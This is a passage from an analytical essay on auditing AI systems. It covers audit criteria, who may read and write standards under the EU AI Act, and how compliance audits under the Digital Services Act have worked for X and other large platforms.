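### Liability and the risk of freezing poor methods

The claim that auditors cannot be held liable without standard practices is too strong. Lam and colleagues worry that auditors who lack such practices may themselves face liability for false assurance.

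If a rejected applicant sued an auditor who had certified the ranking program as "fair", the lack of an agreed criterion would make it hard for the applicant to show that the certificate was false or for the auditor to show that it was true. A court would have to choose a definition of fairness after the event. The auditor could still be liable, but the outcome would be unpredictable, which is bad for both sides. Some cases need no shared criterion. An auditor who claims to have recalculated the results from raw logs but never opened them has given a false account of the work, whatever definition of fairness applies.

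A company and its auditor can also agree on audit criteria in a contract. An applicant rejected by an AI system has no such contract, so public criteria would probably help her more than they would help the company or the auditor.

Clearer liability could discourage companies from volunteering for audits. Liz O'Sullivan, head of the audit firm Parity, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that many legal teams think not knowing how much their models discriminate gives them some protection. A company that fails a published criterion has produced evidence against itself. Compulsory audits are the obvious answer, and 95% of respondents favoured them for at least high-stakes systems.

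Once the law recognises a set of criteria, companies may also have little reason to go beyond it, and any mistakes in it could last for years. Cathy O'Neil, head of the audit firm ORCAA, feared that lawmakers would make the legal definition of an audit "too narrow". O'Sullivan feared that a law requiring audits would attract disingenuous audit firms. In the survey, 47% of respondents wanted regulation to define explicitly what an audit involves, while 53% preferred standards and guidelines without a definition.

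O'Neil's worry was hypothetical, but later research gives it some support. Only 29% of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed dealt with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems. They also cite a finding that 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model alone, while 3% target the whole system. Criteria drawn from this work might cover a chatbot's underlying model in detail but include very little about what happens when a hospital connects the chatbot to patient records.

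Regular revision would reduce the risk but make results harder to compare over time. If the limit drops from five points to four, a pass from last year no longer means the same as a pass from this year. Revising some parts more often than others would help. A duty to state the source and date of the test data is unlikely to become outdated soon, but a particular test of a chatbot's accuracy might within a year.

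### Harms that no list foresaw

Some of the best-known discoveries about AI systems came from people who were not working through a list of criteria. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS is one example. In another, Twitter users noticed bias in how the platform cropped their pictures. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount that the company then published the code and offered cash prizes in 2021 to people who could demonstrate bias in it.

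Outsiders can also choose their own questions. One journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that inside access can be "a trap" because investigators see only a small part of the company. The journalist said that analysing a system's outputs from outside often reveals more.

These cases are a good reason to supplement audits against shared criteria, but a weaker reason to abandon them, because such investigations do not try to cover a whole system. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) treats audits by researchers and civil society as a vital addition to the formal assessments under the AI Act.

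Outsiders' discoveries could also become criteria in the next edition of the list, but only if auditors hear about harm. Costanza-Chock and colleagues found in 2022 that 35% of the 46 auditors who answered a question on reports of bias or harm were unfamiliar with such reporting or did not include it in their audits.

### A common core with sector additions

Many of these objections apply to a single detailed list for every system. A common core with additions for each sector would avoid some of them. Goodman and Trehu expect audits to differ with risk and context, but think that every audit regime must settle who conducts the audit, what it covers, and why and how it is done. In the 2022 survey, 73% of respondents wanted several agencies to regulate AI audits, each in its own field, instead of one central body.

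The table shows how this might work for the ranking program and a melanoma program. All the criteria are invented.

| Common core | Addition for hiring | Addition for melanoma detection |
|---|---|---|
| The company states the source, date and group sizes of its test data | The data come from applicants for similar jobs | A laboratory confirmed each diagnosis |
| The report names the version that the auditor examined | It lists the settings that recruiters can change | It lists the cameras that clinics may use |
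| The result stays within a limit set in advance | Recommendation rates for men and women differ by no more than five points | The program misses no more than 5% of melanomas in any skin-tone group |

A shared core of criteria would let anyone compare how openly two companies describe their tests, even if the companies work in different sectors. Each sector would still have to decide where to set the limits, which is the hardest question. People in the sector know more about the consequences of an error, but they may also be closer to the companies concerned.

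In the study by Ojewale and colleagues, a participant at a large technology company suggested dividing guidance by how binding it is instead of by sector. A short legal minimum would state what companies "must" do, more precise technical guidance would show how they "should" comply, and a list of best practices would show what they "could" do beyond that. This division could be combined with one by sector, since each sector could write its own technical guidance under the same legal minimum. Regulators could then update the guidance without changing the law. But if the "must" level is as vague as "treat applicants fairly", auditors will have to take their criteria from the "should" level, which companies may argue they are free to ignore.

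Sewandono tried a version of the middle position. The thesis merges the 14 frameworks into a general list under seven themes, and people affected by a system rank the themes to decide which ones the audit should cover. For a trial on a crowd-monitoring system in Amsterdam, Sewandono interviewed 20 people at the site in one afternoon. The trial produced a list of questions on privacy, transparency and fairness, but it stopped before anyone answered them because the city wanted some control over which findings were published.

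The method shows that a general list of criteria can be narrowed to a manageable audit, but a theme can drop out if passers-by do not rank it highly. Visitors to a square can say much more about privacy than about whether the software fails in heavy rain. If a core set of criteria is meant to make audits comparable, neither the company nor the people consulted should be able to remove parts of it.

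General-purpose models complicate the division by sector, because the same language model can be used in a hiring program and in a medical device. Its developer could meet the core criteria once, while the sector additions would apply to the finished products. The companies that build those products would need information about the model, which they may not have. Davis and colleagues found that model providers and the companies that build on their models rarely worked together on audits that covered both.

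## Which criteria exist, who can read them and who writes them

Lam and colleagues want audit criteria to be public, but criteria can be open in one respect and closed in another. Four questions bring out the differences:

- Can anyone read the criteria free of charge?
- May anyone use them, translate them or adapt them?
- Can outsiders see who wrote them, and how?
- Could the people affected take part?

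Suppose the program that ranks job applicants has passed an audit, and a rejected applicant wants to know what the pass means. She can look this up if the criteria are free to read. If her trade union wants to add a condition about part-time workers, it also needs permission to change the text. Drafting records would show whether the five-point limit came from research or from the internal policy of a company that sells such programs. If the union had taken part in the drafting, it could have argued for a lower limit.

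### ForHumanity's yes-or-no criteria

ForHumanity, a US non-profit founded in 2016, writes criteria for independent audits of AI systems. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023) lists laws that the criteria follow, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the UK's Children's Code, the EU AI Act and New York City's hiring law. Each criterion is meant to be binary, so a company either complies or does not. The group has more than 1,500 contributors from around the world and describes its process as open and transparent. It wants governments to approve the criteria and make the audits compulsory. Until they do, a ForHumanity certificate is a private organisation's view that a company complies with the law.

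The manual is free to read under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC-ND), which lets anyone copy and share it with credit but prohibits commercial use and the distribution of altered versions. A hospital group that adapted the manual for melanoma software, for example, could not publish its version without permission. ForHumanity separately licenses the firms that issue its certificates.

The ban on changes has a sensible purpose, because two certificates might again mean different things if every auditor could edit the list and keep its name. But ForHumanity could also prevent that by allowing altered versions only under another name, as many open-source software projects do. Under the present licence, someone who finds a mistake has to persuade ForHumanity to correct it.

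Even the official list varies from place to place, because ForHumanity puts local law above its own values. It supports gender equality, for example, but would leave it out of criteria for a country that does not hold that principle. Socioeconomic status is a protected characteristic in Scotland but not in the United States, so a bias audit would examine different groups in the two places. Deferring to local law respects elected governments, but it means certificates from two countries may not be comparable.

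Some criteria refer to "Relevant Legal Frameworks", which means whatever equality, consumer or other laws apply to the company. ForHumanity uses the phrase so that it need not rewrite the criteria whenever a law changes. But the phrase casts doubt on whether the criteria are binary, because an auditor must decide which laws are relevant before answering yes or no on whether the company considered them, and two lawyers might list different laws.

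### Standards for sale

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, publish ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its work with AI. CEN and CENELEC are private European organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. At the Commission's request, they are writing standards for the AI Act, including EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires.

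All four organisations normally charge for their standards. The German national body, DIN (2026), offers the draft of EN 18286 in a German and English edition from €149.80. That is a small expense for a company that sells high-risk software, but it would probably matter to a rejected applicant who wants to check one clause, especially if they also had to buy a second standard to get the answer.

Buying a copy of a standard does not give the buyer the right to share it. The European Commission (2025), in a decision on access to environmental standards, quoted ISO's copyright notice, under which nobody may reproduce any part of a standard or post it on an intranet without written permission. An auditor who judged a company against such a standard could name the standard in a public report but could not attach the full text, so readers would have to buy their own copies.

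ISO/IEC 42001 also differs from the other two sets because it is not based on a law. It was finished before the EU adopted the AI Act, and it uses the word "risk" differently. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) explains that ISO means risk to the organisation, whereas the Act means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could carefully manage the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity from its ranking program while paying much less attention to the applicants it wrongly rejects. The Commission has ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 is unsuitable for meeting Article 17 of the Act.

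Other criteria exist without an AI law behind them. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has issued AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services, and IEEE, the engineers' association, certifies AI systems under its CertifAIEd programme.

| | ForHumanity | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Law behind the criteria** | GDPR, UK Children's Code, EU AI Act, New York City's hiring law and others | None | EU AI Act, Article 17 |
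| **Free to read** | Yes | No | No, but free on request once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal |
| **Free to use and adapt** | Non-commercial sharing only, with no altered versions | Only with permission | Only with permission |
| **Visible drafting** | Open, by ForHumanity's own account | Very little public information | Progress reports, but no public minutes or list of participants |
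| **Taking part** | As one of its contributors | Through a national standards body | Through a national standards body, which also collects comments on the finished draft |

ForHumanity's criteria do better than EN 18286 on every question about openness, but EN 18286 could acquire a legal status that they lack. Under two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, that status affects who may read the standard.

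### James Elliott and Public.Resource.Org

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must assume, until someone shows otherwise, that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

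In the first ruling, from 2016, the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law, even though a private organisation wrote it, and that the Court can therefore interpret it. James Elliott Construction was in a dispute with another Irish company over crushed stone it had bought for a building that later cracked. An Irish court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard for such stone.

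The Court relied partly on the Commission's control over the process. The European Ombudsman noted in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Commission must subject the standards bodies to "detailed monitoring" and check the final text before citing it. The judges did not have to decide whether the public could read the standard for free.

In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused, and the General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions on appeal. According to its press release, *The European harmonised technical standards on the safety of toys* (2024), the standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, so there is an overriding public interest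 in disclosing them.

After the judgment, CEN and CENELEC said that harmonised standards remained under copyright, Euronews (2024) reported, while the winning side's lawyers predicted "a full reset of the European Standardisation System". The standards bodies were right that the Court had not ruled against them on copyright. The two non-profits had asked it to find that copyright did not protect the standards, but it decided the case on the public interest alone and did not examine that argument.

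The Commission still treats the standards as protected by copyright. In its 2025 decision on environmental standards, it cited the General Court's finding that the toy standards were original enough for copyright. The Court of Justice had already set aside the judgment containing that finding, which weakens the Commission's support.

### How access works now

On 31 May 2024, soon after their win, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know asked the Commission for 15 standards on environmental management and greenhouse gases. The Commission replied on 13 November, long after the legal deadline, with a link to an online platform. Anyone with an EU account can log in and read the requested standards there free of charge, but cannot download, print or forward them. The Commission had the complete text of one of the standards, on environmental labels, only in German.

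The two organisations objected that the EU publishes its other laws as ordinary web pages and PDF files. They asked for the same format, or for the password that would remove the restrictions. The European Commission refused in February 2025. It said the files had come from CEN already protected, that it did not know the password, and that it had to balance transparency against the copyright holders' rights.

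Reading a standard on a screen may be enough for the rejected applicant. An auditor can check the wording of a clause this way but cannot print it for the audit file, and a researcher cannot publish the text with comments. Readers have to request standards individually, so they also need to know which one to ask for.

None of this helps with a standard that the Commission has not yet cited. In its reply to an Ombudsman inquiry, dated 12 February 2026, the Commission said it had cited no harmonised standards for the AI Act. It argued that drafts fall outside the 2024 ruling because they have no legal effects. Meanwhile, companies preparing for the Act have to buy the drafts.

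The present arrangement is under legal challenge from ISO and IEC, which sued the Commission in December 2024 for disclosing their texts. *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists among their complaints that the Commission failed to consult them and failed to consider whether the public interest extends to international standards as distinct from harmonised ones. The distinction matters because CEN and CENELEC often adopt international standards as their own. If ISO and IEC win, part of what a harmonised standard requires might become hard to access again.

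### Who pays if reading is free

Standards bodies argue that they charge for standards because somebody has to fund their work. *Is it really all about the money* points out that they hold the copyright in harmonised standards and rely on sales to finance standardisation. Under this model, the companies that use a standard pay for it, and taxpayers contribute less than they would if governments drafted the standards.

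Losing that income could lead the national bodies to raise their membership fees. A multinational could easily pay, but a small company or a consumer group might drop out. Fewer people would then be able to influence the standards, even though more could read them. Public funding would avoid this problem, though the EU would have to find the money.

The counterargument is the ordinary principle that people should be able to read the law that applies to them. This principle is especially strong for the AI Act because high-risk systems often harm people other than their buyers. A toy manufacturer can treat the price of a standard as a business expense, but a job applicant would have to pay it personally.

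In their response to the EU's Single Market Strategy, CEN and CENELEC (2025) called for "free readability" while upholding copyright, which is close to what the Commission's platform already offers. Companies that use a standard every day would probably still buy a copy that they can print and share with staff, but it is uncertain how much income these sales would preserve.

### Who sits on the committee

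CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. They don't publish a list of its members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, tried to compile one from LinkedIn profiles, posts and other online sources.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people. Of these, 54 represented corporations and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The group acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm everyone's membership. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, but agreed in January 2025 that industry made up the majority.

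A year later the Commission cited a survey that suggested otherwise. In 2025 a JTC 21 group that works on inclusiveness had sent the experts a questionnaire, and in the results civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. The results are on a platform that only members can use, so outsiders cannot check how many experts answered or how the survey defined its categories.

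Consultants may account for much of the difference. Without the 24 consultants, corporations make up only 38% of the people Corporate Europe Observatory found. If consultants could call themselves independent in the survey, both counts might be roughly right. Their category depends on who pays them, which they do not have to disclose publicly.

A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. National bodies vote on draft standards, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then learning that "they all have the same line manager". An official in a national committee estimated that at most five people write the standards. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although heads of delegation must present the position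 their national body has agreed. Much of this comes from anonymous interviews with people who were unhappy with the process, so it is better evidence of how influence can work than of how often it succeeds.

Civil society has some influence too. Four organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, receive EU money to take part in standardisation. They have no vote, but Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. The Commission's average annual support ranges from €366,000 for the trade unions to €1.65 million for the small businesses, and it has to cover work on all standards, including those for machinery and toys. An organisation with one or two experts would struggle to attend even all the meetings on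 AI.

According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, large technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as its answer to Article 17 of the AI Act. A Microsoft employee edited both the standard and the corresponding European project. Other experts objected that the standard dealt with organisations, whereas the Act deals with products. In the end the European committee went through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and departing from the rest.

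The companies did not get the standard they wanted, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and Corporate Europe Observatory treats the episode as evidence of corporate power. The episode also suggests that the committee can resist pressure when the legal text clearly conflicts with an industry proposal. It is less reassuring about words such as "acceptable", where the Act gives objectors nothing so definite to cite.

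### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the Commission to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests.

Anjinho opened an inquiry in September. She was struck by the Commission's earlier statement to the group that it "is not responsible for the content they produce", which seemed hard to reconcile with the case law on monitoring.

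In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the work closely, but maintained that standardisation is a private, consensus-based activity in which its officials observe and advise but do not draft. Seven of them were registered as observers in JTC 21. The Commission's main safeguard is to review each finished standard before citing it in the Official Journal. Member states and the European Parliament can object after that.

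The Commission had already held a trial run in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. They used a checklist that CEN, CENELEC and the Commission had agreed on. Under it, a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible and allow objective verification. These requirements are close to what accountants mean by reliable criteria. An auditor would be much better off with a standard that met them than with the Act alone.

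Such a review can establish whether a standard reflects the law, but it does not show outsiders the choices the committee made while drafting it. If the committee considered limits of three, five and ten points and chose ten, a reviewer might reasonably find that ten lies within the law. The public would not learn that the committee had rejected three, or who had argued against it. The Commission is also under pressure to accept a merely adequate text, because the standards are already late and every rejection would leave companies without one for longer.

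The Commission also defended the committee's confidentiality, arguing that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It said that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to the committee would exclude companies that build AI systems, and so deprive the committee of technical knowledge. CEN and CENELEC added that they had done more than usual to keep the public informed, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness. They also said that every draft goes through a public enquiry open to all interested parties.

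Some confidentiality is easy to justify. The committee's code of conduct forbids experts to reveal who said what in a meeting without the speaker's consent, and an engineer may well speak more frankly about a product's weaknesses if competitors cannot quote her by name. This justifies leaving names out of the minutes, but a public list of members and their employers would not reveal anyone's remarks or any text that the standards bodies hope to sell. The Commission's point about conflicts of interest is similarly limited, because a rule could require experts to disclose their interests without excluding anyone.

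Whether the public has a legal right to such information remains open. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out that the Court of Justice had ruled only on finished and approved standards and had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), credits the Commission with concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and a meaningful review of the substance before approval, and notes its work to involve more of civil society. But Anjinho stressed that transparency matters in designing any measure that will play a key role in implementing EU law,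 and she suggested ways for the Commission to encourage the standards bodies to be more transparent.

The Ombudsman made no finding against the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory got official support for more openness, but it did not get any names published. The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Commission can only encourage CEN and CENELEC to go beyond what EU law requires of them.

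Changing the law could achieve more. The EU is revising its regulation on standardisation, and KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* reported that the Commission intended to present a proposal at the end of the third quarter of 2026. Guillaume Roty, head of the Commission's standards policy unit, told a hearing at the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body, that the revision should put the Court's rulings into effect and improve participation by all stakeholders. The first aim would bring free access to finished standards. The Court has not required the drafting to be opened, so lawmakers who wanted that would have to add it themselves.

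## Compliance with a law and assurance about a system

A pass means only that a system met the audit criteria, even when the public can read those criteria and see how a committee drafted them. A rejected applicant might still take a pass to mean that the ranking program is fair. People use the word "assurance" in two senses, which makes this mistake more likely.

In accounting, assurance is an auditor's level of confidence in a conclusion, however narrow that conclusion is. After checking a large sample of records, an auditor might have reasonable assurance that an employer kept every applicant's score for two years. Checking more records would make the auditor more confident of this, but it would not show whether the scores were any good.

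General assurance is confidence that a system is safe, fair or well governed, regardless of what any particular law requires. A compliance audit can give reasonable assurance that a company obeyed a law without giving any general assurance about its product.

Lam and colleagues tend to conflate compliance with a law and assurance about a system. Their criterion audit is deliberately narrow, but they also want audits to reassure people that AI systems "function in ways that mitigate harms and uphold human values". An audit against a law can provide that reassurance only for the harms the law covers.

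### Four hiring programs

Suppose a law imposes two duties on employers. They must tell applicants in good time that a program will rank them, and the program's recommendation rates for men and women must stay within five percentage points of each other. Suppose also that a program is sound if it picks out people who can do the job and puts no group at an unfair disadvantage. Four employers might then look like this:

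| | The program is sound | The program is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **The employer complies** | Applicants get the notice, and the program picks capable people from every group | Applicants get the notice, and the program marks down everyone over 50 |
| **The employer breaks the law** | The program picks equally well, but the employer forgot to send the notice | Nobody gets a notice, and the program recommends 30% of men and 10% of women |

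A compliance audit would pass both employers in the top row. A 55-year-old who relied on the pass would be badly misled in one of the two cases, even though the auditor made no mistake. The audit would fail the employer that forgot the notice. That result is correct, since applicants have a right to the notice however well the program treats them, but it is not evidence against the program.

A law with more requirements would catch more unsound programs. If legislators added a limit for age groups, the program that marks down older people would fail the audit. But legislators would first have to agree on the limit, and an employer using a sound program could break any requirement they add.

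### Criteria as a stand-in for the law

In practice, an auditor checks criteria that somebody wrote to express the law, and those criteria may not match it. The four cases assume instead that the auditor can see directly whether an employer obeys the law.

The invented law requires notice "in good time". Suppose the audit criterion defines this as at least ten days before the program ranks the applicant. If a court later decides that the law requires 14 days, an employer that gave 11 days' notice will have broken the law even though it passed the audit. If the court instead decides that three days are enough, an employer that gave five days' notice will have failed the audit despite obeying the law.

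When a law imposes several duties, the criteria can be too lax on one and too strict on another, so both mismatches can occur at once. The diagram shows 100 imaginary programs, of which 70 pass the criteria and 60 comply with the law.

```
 Systems that pass the criteria
+-----------------------------------+
|                                   |
|   20 pass         +---------------+-------------------+
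|   but break       |               |                   |
|   the law         |   50 pass     |   10 comply       |
|                   |   and comply  |   but fail        |
|                   |               |                   |
+-------------------+---------------+                   |
                    |                                   |
                    +-----------------------------------+
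                      Systems that comply with the law

 Outside both boxes: 20 that neither pass nor comply
```

Only 50 of the 70 programs that pass are lawful, or about 71%, even if every auditor applied the criteria perfectly.

When an unlawful program passes an audit, applicants suffer first. They may never complain, because the certificate leads them to believe that nothing is wrong. The employer suffers later if a regulator or court finds the breach, since passing an audit does not make the program lawful. When a lawful program fails, the employer pays for changes that the law never required, or gives up the program. Small companies are especially at risk because they are less able to afford to dispute the result.

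Whoever writes the criteria therefore decides who carries more of the risk. If the notice period were raised from ten days to 20, fewer unlawful programs would pass and more lawful ones would fail. A company that writes its own criteria has a reason to prefer the shorter period, at least while enforcement seems unlikely.

Neither the auditor nor the writer of the criteria can settle what the law requires. A regulator can publish guidance or impose a fine, but a court can overrule it, and the Court of Justice has final authority on EU law. Until a court has ruled on an unclear duty, an auditor's conclusion about it is an informed prediction of how a court would rule.

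### The audit rules of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the clearest existing model of a compulsory compliance audit for large digital services. At least once a year, an independent auditor must check whether each very large platform or search engine meets its duties under the Act. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* contains the detailed rules for these audits.

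These audits will soon cover ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The first audited period starts four months after a service receives notice of its designation, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that start, so ChatGPT's first report should be complete by about the end of 2027. For chat functions built on large language models, the Commission expects auditors to begin with the company's own controls and to use a wider mix of methods if those controls are weak.

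#### The level of assurance

Auditors must reach their conclusions with reasonable assurance, which the European Commission defines as a "high but not absolute" level. The audit firm Forvis Mazars had recommended limited assurance, the lower level, for 2024 and reasonable assurance from 2025, once platforms and auditors shared an understanding of the criteria. The Commission insisted on reasonable assurance from the start because it wanted the highest level of rigour.

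Forvis Mazars had identified a real problem, but limited assurance would not have solved it, because two auditors who disagree about what "effective" means would still disagree if they did less work.

#### Audit risk

Before testing anything, the auditor must estimate the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion on each duty. This audit risk has three parts:

- **Inherent risk** comes from the service and the duty themselves. A video site popular with children has more of it under child-protection rules than a hotel-booking site.
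- **Control risk** is the chance that the company's own checks will miss an error in what it tells the auditor.
- **Detection risk** is the chance that the auditor will miss the error as well.

Financial auditors sometimes multiply the three, although the Commission does not prescribe this. If there is a 40% chance of a serious error, a 50% chance that the company misses it and a 10% chance that the auditor misses it, the audit risk is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2%. The auditor can lower the 10% figure by testing more.

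None of the three parts includes the chance that the criteria misstate the law. In the example of the 100 imaginary programs, an auditor could reduce all three to zero and still pass 20 programs that break the law.

#### The source of the criteria

The European Commission defines audit criteria as "the criteria against which the auditing organisation assesses compliance", which is circular. The rules require the platform to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor must define the criteria based on them. The auditor then designs the tests without influence from the platform.

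Starting with the platform's benchmarks makes practical sense because the duties are new, a hotel-booking site and a social network need different measures, and each company knows its own systems best. But it also means that the platform writes the first draft of the criteria for its own audit. The Commission protects the auditor's independence in testing much better than in choosing those criteria.

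Some of the duties leave a lot to judgment. For example, a platform must reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and children, and the auditor must assess whether its measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". As part of this assessment, the auditor compares how the platform dealt with a risk before and after introducing a measure.

Suppose a platform adds warnings to suspected scam advertisements, and users' reports of scams fall from 100 a day to 80. The auditor can measure the fall, but the Commission does not specify how large it must be. Reports may also have fallen because users stopped reporting the scams they saw.

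#### The three outcomes

For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- **Positive:** the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks about its benchmarks or suggests improvements that would not change the conclusion.
- **Negative:** the platform did not comply.

A platform that meets its own weak benchmark may therefore get a "positive with comments" conclusion. The auditor could arguably reach a negative conclusion if the benchmark falls short of the law, since the conclusion concerns the legal duty. But the regulation's explanatory recitals suggest "positive with comments" when a platform meets its benchmarks and the auditor has doubts about them.

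The overall opinion is negative if the auditor reaches even one negative conclusion. There is no separate outcome for a lack of evidence. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance has to explain why.

### Two audits of X

X, formerly Twitter, had different auditors in the first two rounds. FTI Consulting wrote X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), which covers the year to August 2024. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers the following ten months.

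BDO lists "making interpretations" and developing benchmarks among X's responsibilities. In the audit, several legal phrases have these definitions:

| Wording of the law | What X has to do | Definition in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| "without undue delay" | Confirm that it has received a report of illegal content | Within seven days |
| "promptly" | Tell the authorities about a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Within 24 hours |
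| "machine-readable" | Publish a summary of its terms | Accessible online, so that software can extract the information |
| "diligent, objective and proportionate" | Enforce its rules on content | In accordance with X's policies |

The 24-hour limit works as an audit criterion because an auditor can check it against a log of cases. That check does not establish whether 24 hours is prompt enough when someone's life is in danger. The seven-day limit made no practical difference, because BDO found that X sends the confirmations automatically.

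The last definition is much weaker than the law. The DSA requires X to enforce its rules with due regard to users' fundamental rights. If that only means following X's own policies, X could pass the audit even if those policies are unfair.

FTI had looked at how X enforced its rules and found inconsistencies. Accounts with many followers or "verified" status seemed to get different treatment. A year later, BDO gave X a positive conclusion on the same duty after questioning X and reading its published rules and terms. X may have fixed the problem in the meantime, but those two procedures could hardly show that.

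BDO also gave a positive conclusion on the duty to explain content rules in the terms of service, while stating that X "partially complied" with it. Under the Commission's rules, "positive" means that the platform complied, so the inconsistency may be a drafting slip.

FTI set more of the criteria itself. In the report that X published, FTI judged the company's measures against systemic risks ineffective because X did not measure whether its controls worked, had not applied the measures to its algorithms and had weak age checks. Most of these reasons concern X's procedures rather than the amount of harm on the platform, so FTI, though willing to fail its client, also judged effectiveness largely by procedures.

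FTI defined reasonable assurance itself, as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee" that is adequate given the likely benefits. It did so "absent any other definition", although the Commission had already published one.

#### The advertising archive

Very large platforms must keep a public archive of the advertisements they show. FTI found that X complied with this duty but recommended a better search function. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), the archive lacked essential data and was hard to access.

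If the Commission is right, X's archive probably belongs in the left-hand part of the diagram, with the systems that pass but break the law. But the Commission and FTI may have looked at different evidence or periods, and the EU courts can still review a fine. FTI had warned that its audit did not prejudge any proceedings by EU institutions.

#### Duties under investigation

X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and then hired BDO. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry group that advises auditors in many cases to withhold a conclusion on any duty the Commission is investigating. BDO therefore reached no conclusion on ten provisions, including the main ones on systemic risk.

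BDO explained that it had not seen the Commission's evidence or the benchmarks behind the investigation. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Whatever the reason, the public loses an independent opinion on the duties that most worry the regulator. FTI had shown that an auditor could reach conclusions during an investigation, at the risk of being wrong.

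The change looks like the opinion shopping that Lam and colleagues warn about, but X's motive can only be inferred. The DSA lets platforms change auditors, and some other EU audit rules require periodic changes.

The investigations also made the overall results confusing. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because it could not assess those ten provisions, although it reached no negative conclusion on any duty. KPMG notes that the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because of ongoing investigations. A reader who saw only the overall results would think X had done worse.

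### Vague duties across all the platforms

Albert reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that auditors mostly checked procedures when they assessed systemic risks. They looked at whether the platform had documented a process, linked each risk to a measure and kept its paperwork in line with the Act.

For example, a platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact". In at least three audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, the auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out such an assessment. They could recommend this without deciding whether a particular feature had needed an assessment, which would have required them to set a threshold for "critical".

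KPMG, which itself audits platforms under the DSA, compared the 23 reports from the 2025 round. The results differed sharply from duty to duty:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
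| Notify people in time of decisions on content they reported, and of how to challenge them | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

Auditors seldom failed a platform on the two vaguest duties but often commented on them. KPMG attributes this partly to the duties' "broad and subjective interpretation". The duty to notify people produced the most failures of any in the Act. An auditor can check that duty by comparing the date of a decision with the date of the notice, but an auditor who finds a measure "unreasonable" must defend that judgement against a paying client. Vague wording therefore seems to make auditors less likely to fail a platform, although platforms may also be worse at sending notices than at managing risk.

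The overall opinions were much less informative than the conclusions on individual duties. Across all duties, 79% of the conclusions in 2025 were positive and 6% negative, yet 19 of the 23 platforms received a negative overall opinion. Failing one duty is enough for a negative overall opinion, so a platform that sent some notices late gets the same result as one that failed on a dozen duties.

### A yardstick from the regulator

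The DSA requires only "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect children online. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on such protection. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies in the latest round of risk reports compared their child-protection processes with these guidelines, which they had not done the year before.

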